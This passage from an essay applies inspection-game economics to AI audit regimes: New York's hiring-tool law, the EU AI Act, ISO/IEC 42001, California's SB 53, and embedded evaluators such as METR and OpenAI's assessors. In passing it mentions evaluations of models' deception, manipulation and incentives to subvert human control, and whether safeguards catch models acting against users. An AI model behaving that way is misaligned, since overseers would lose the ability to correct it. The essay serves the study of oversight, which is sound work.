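Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An earlier count of 267 employers, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, found 14 and 12. The roughly 95% of employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only employers that use such a tool and leaves them to judge whether they do. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer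 whose managers make the final choice can properly treat itself as exempt. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because no one can tell from a missing audit whether an employer violated the law.

Suppose that 46 of every 1,000 employers post an audit, as in the students' sample. If 50 of the 1,000 use a tool covered by the law, 4 of those 50 (8%) are in violation. If 300 use one, 254 of them (85%) are in violation. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell these situations apart. The unravelling argument, in which buyers treat a missing certificate as bad news, fails here because most employers that post no audit may have nothing to disclose.

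Nearly all the published audits report ratios above 0.8, the threshold US regulators use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. Consumer Reports cites research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below that threshold, so employers with bad results may be keeping them private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to risk the city's fine rather than publish. The prospect of publishing bad results therefore raises *g*, the gain from a violation, for the employers whose tools most need attention.

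The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is the inspector, and it has seldom found violations. The state comptroller audited its work in December 2025 and judged enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and missed 17 potential cases that the comptroller's staff found. If all 17 were real violations, the department's reviews caught about 6% of violations, so *d* was about 0.06.

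The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that uses an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe between $125,000 and $374,000. Suppose it saves $20,000 by skipping the audit.

| Chance that a review detects the violation | Total fine | Share of employers the city would have to review each year |
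|---|---|---|
| 6% | $125,000 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 6% | $374,000 | 89% |
| 90% | $125,000 | 18% |

Better reviews would therefore do more than higher fines, at least for employers that fear only the fine. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Complaints are a poor substitute for reviews because applicants rarely know that software has screened them. Fisher Phillips describes proposed state bills that would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. These bills would raise the penalty, but applicants would still have trouble noticing violations.

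A cheaper fix would be to require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool. Failing to answer would then itself be a violation, and the department could check whether a "no" was true.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The same hiring software will face almost the opposite rules in the European Union. The AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring and education among its "high-risk" uses, and sets requirements for data, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. But for most of these uses, no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale. The provider assesses its own product, signs a declaration that it meets the requirements, and adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods.

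Outside assessment is mandatory for some products. AI used as a safety component of a medical device, for example, goes through the same assessment as the device. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces, need an outside assessor unless they follow official technical standards in full. These assessors, called *notified bodies*, need approval from a national authority. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore resembles the certifier in Strausz's model. One difference is that losing its approval could end a notified body's business even if buyers never learn of a false certificate.

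A provider can also decide that its system falls outside the high-risk category, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Employers in New York have similar discretion, but a European provider has to document its reasons, and an inspector can ask for them.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay let companies wait for overdue technical standards, but it also rewarded those that had not prepared. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare for the new date, which is the commitment problem from the inspection game.

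Once the rules apply, national authorities will be able to fine most violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If violating saves this company €1 million and an inspection detects the violation half the time, inspecting 6.7% of such companies would be enough to deter it at the maximum fine. If authorities typically impose a tenth of the maximum, they would have to inspect 67%. Since self-assessment produces no outside report, they will have to find most violations themselves.

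The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of all these regimes, the Commission's powers are the closest to those of the inspector in the game-theory models, who can choose to audit and then impose a penalty. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models but allows exceptions, including when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

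### What an ISO certificate attests

A company that wants a label can now seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. A certification body checks whether the company has a working *management system*, meaning assigned responsibilities, written policies, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. The company chooses and pays the certification body. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

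The certification body does not certify that any model is safe, accurate or unbiased. Two companies could hold the same certificate while one accepts risks the other would refuse, provided both follow their own procedures. A certificate can also cover only part of a company, so a buyer has to check which parts it covers. The detailed audit report usually stays private.

A good reason to certify procedures is that they change more slowly than models. *AI Certification* recommended building programmes around lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating technical criteria as the technology changes. It also found that existing AI programmes certified systems, individuals and organisations but neglected management processes, a gap that the ISO standard has since filled.

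But the reputation argument for honest certification is weak here, because it relies on buyers discovering false certificates. The buyer of a hiring tool may never find out that the vendor's risk committee did not meet. Even a failure of the tool would not prove the certificate false, since good procedures do not prevent every failure. The main check on a certification body is therefore the accreditation body that supervises it.

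Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. In August 2026, METR came to study how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the certificate could not have shown.

### Frameworks that developers write themselves

US state law regulates the most advanced models mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an audit, so developers may report that no outside evaluator took part. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

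A developer that writes its own standard can make it easy to meet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so every company could have scored higher by adopting what its competitors already do. Most frameworks did not give a measurable level of acceptable risk, which makes it hard to show that a company has taken more risk than it said it would accept.

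The laws can discourage precise promises. A developer could be penalized for continuing to train past a threshold at which it promised to pause, but it risks little if it promised only to "consider" pausing. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The frameworks may matter more as public promises that journalists, employees and investors can compare with a company's conduct.

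### Evaluators inside the developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed more demanding audits of the most advanced AI developers. Their plan covers the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, and ranks audits by four *AI Assurance Levels*. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

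In current audits, the chance of detection *d* may therefore be much lower for violations a company deliberately hides than for honest mistakes. The models usually assume that every violation is equally likely to be detected, so Perez-Richet and Skreta's analysis of falsified tests is a better guide to a company that would hide its violations.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation. They also suggest that government buyers require audits, so that a developer that failed one would lose sales. Neither proposal binds developers at present. The audits that have begun are voluntary, although Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Paris Call for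 AI Safety and Security, a declaration of November 2026, promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

METR's arrangement with Anthropic provides the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

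Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that gave Anthropic more control, letting it veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review under the later terms left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of research. Part of the reason must be that the first review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team spent weeks working with confidential data and so had more to leave out.

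A veto does the most damage when outsiders don't know that an evaluation is under way, because the company can then bury a bad result unnoticed. If the company has announced the evaluation, outsiders will at least ask why no report appeared. Announcing each evaluation at the start therefore partly substitutes for giving up the veto, and it reveals nothing confidential.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, announced in November 2026, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research has four months to examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more here than in most industries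 because OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time a finding appears.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily.

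By December 4 the limits had become a problem for at least one assessor, Apollo. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. The public knows this because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a clean audit.

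### Paid by donors, dependent on access

The researchers in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. METR already takes no payment from the companies it assesses, apart from free use of their models. It relies on donations, refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR needs access to do its work, and a developer can decline to renew it. Such an evaluator may therefore weigh a frank report against future access, much as Strausz's certifier weighs a bribe against future fees. But patience makes Strausz's certifier harder to bribe, whereas it makes an evaluator more lenient if the developer would exclude a harsh one. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that METR still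 criticizes developers despite this pressure, but outsiders can't observe the criticisms an evaluator withholds.

With public funding and a legal right of access, evaluators would not depend on AI companies for money or access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

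### When nobody can say what counts as a violation

In the inspection game, an audit either finds a violation or does not. METR's results on research at Anthropic were much less clear. Its main measure compares recent growth in the models' benchmark scores with growth in earlier years. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores had lately grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include 2, the factor that Anthropic said in its public report it had "not yet" reached.

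More access might not have settled the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Cotra sees a general problem here, because AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support those terms.

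A disputed standard undermines deterrence even when audits are certain, because a company can exceed a threshold, disagree with the auditor and lose little when customers can't judge who is right. Vague findings can also penalise an honest company that publishes its doubts, while a competitor that measures nothing appears to have no problem. Auditors can already deter violations of simpler promises, such as running a particular test before release or monitoring every internal use of a model, because whether a company kept such a promise is a question of fact.

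Audit findings also go out of date quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report on November 5, but the review covered the models as of July 15, almost four months earlier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of an audit, and recommend that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. In Varas and colleagues' terms, the effect of effort fades fast, so rare inspections give a developer little incentive to make that effort.

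### Has public scoring changed what developers disclose?

Since 2023 a team led from Stanford University has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Most concern what a developer discloses about its data, computing power, model and users. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes company documents to show that Anthropic gets training data from web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotators and internal generation. The index measures openness, so a developer could score well by disclosing dangerous practices.

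| Round | Developers | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators, with new companies such as DeepSeek and xAI |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that scoring gets developers to disclose more. Developers who took part disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it may have been easy to release once somebody asked, in which case the request mattered as much as the fear of a low score.

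The later fall is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. Companies that appeared in several rounds offer a better comparison, though the new indicators affect their scores too. Meta came first in 2023 with 54 points and scored 60 in 2024, but in 2025 it dropped to 31 and was no longer near the top, despite three rounds of publicity. A drop that large probably reflects less disclosure as well as the new indicators.

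IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the leading developers scored in the middle, and the Stanford team suggests that they want to avoid a very low score but gain nothing from a very high one. This fits a simple comparison of gains and losses. Disclosure can help competitors, and few customers seem to choose a model by its transparency score, so a developer will disclose just enough to avoid attention. The facial recognition companies named in *Gender Shades* had a stronger reason to act, because the audit exposed a specific failure that their customers could understand and their engineers could fix.

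### Assumptions and regimes

Lukyanov's models assume that a detected violation ends the relationship, but with embedded evaluators, the developer can end it by dismissing the evaluator. The table compares this assumption and four other common ones with each regime.

| Regime | Outsiders observe the audit | The firm knows the penalty | The auditor is independent | The product is stable | A violation ends the relationship |
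|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Only if the employer posts it | Yes for the fine, no for lawsuits | Partly: the employer or vendor chooses and pays | Often, between yearly audits | No, the employer pays and continues |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Rarely, since most providers assess themselves | Only the maximum | No for self-assessment, partly for notified bodies | Major changes need a new assessment | Possible: authorities can order a product off the market |
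| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate, but usually not the report | Withdrawal is known, lost sales are not | Partly: the company pays, an accreditation body supervises | Yes for procedures, no for models | Only the certificate ends |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | Up to $1 million per violation | No auditor required | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with redactions | No fine, unknown loss of trust | Yes for money, no for access | No | No, but Anthropic can end METR's access |
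| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, with possible redactions and delays | No fine, unknown loss of trust | Partly: OpenAI must agree to the scope and access | No | No, and the pilots are temporary |
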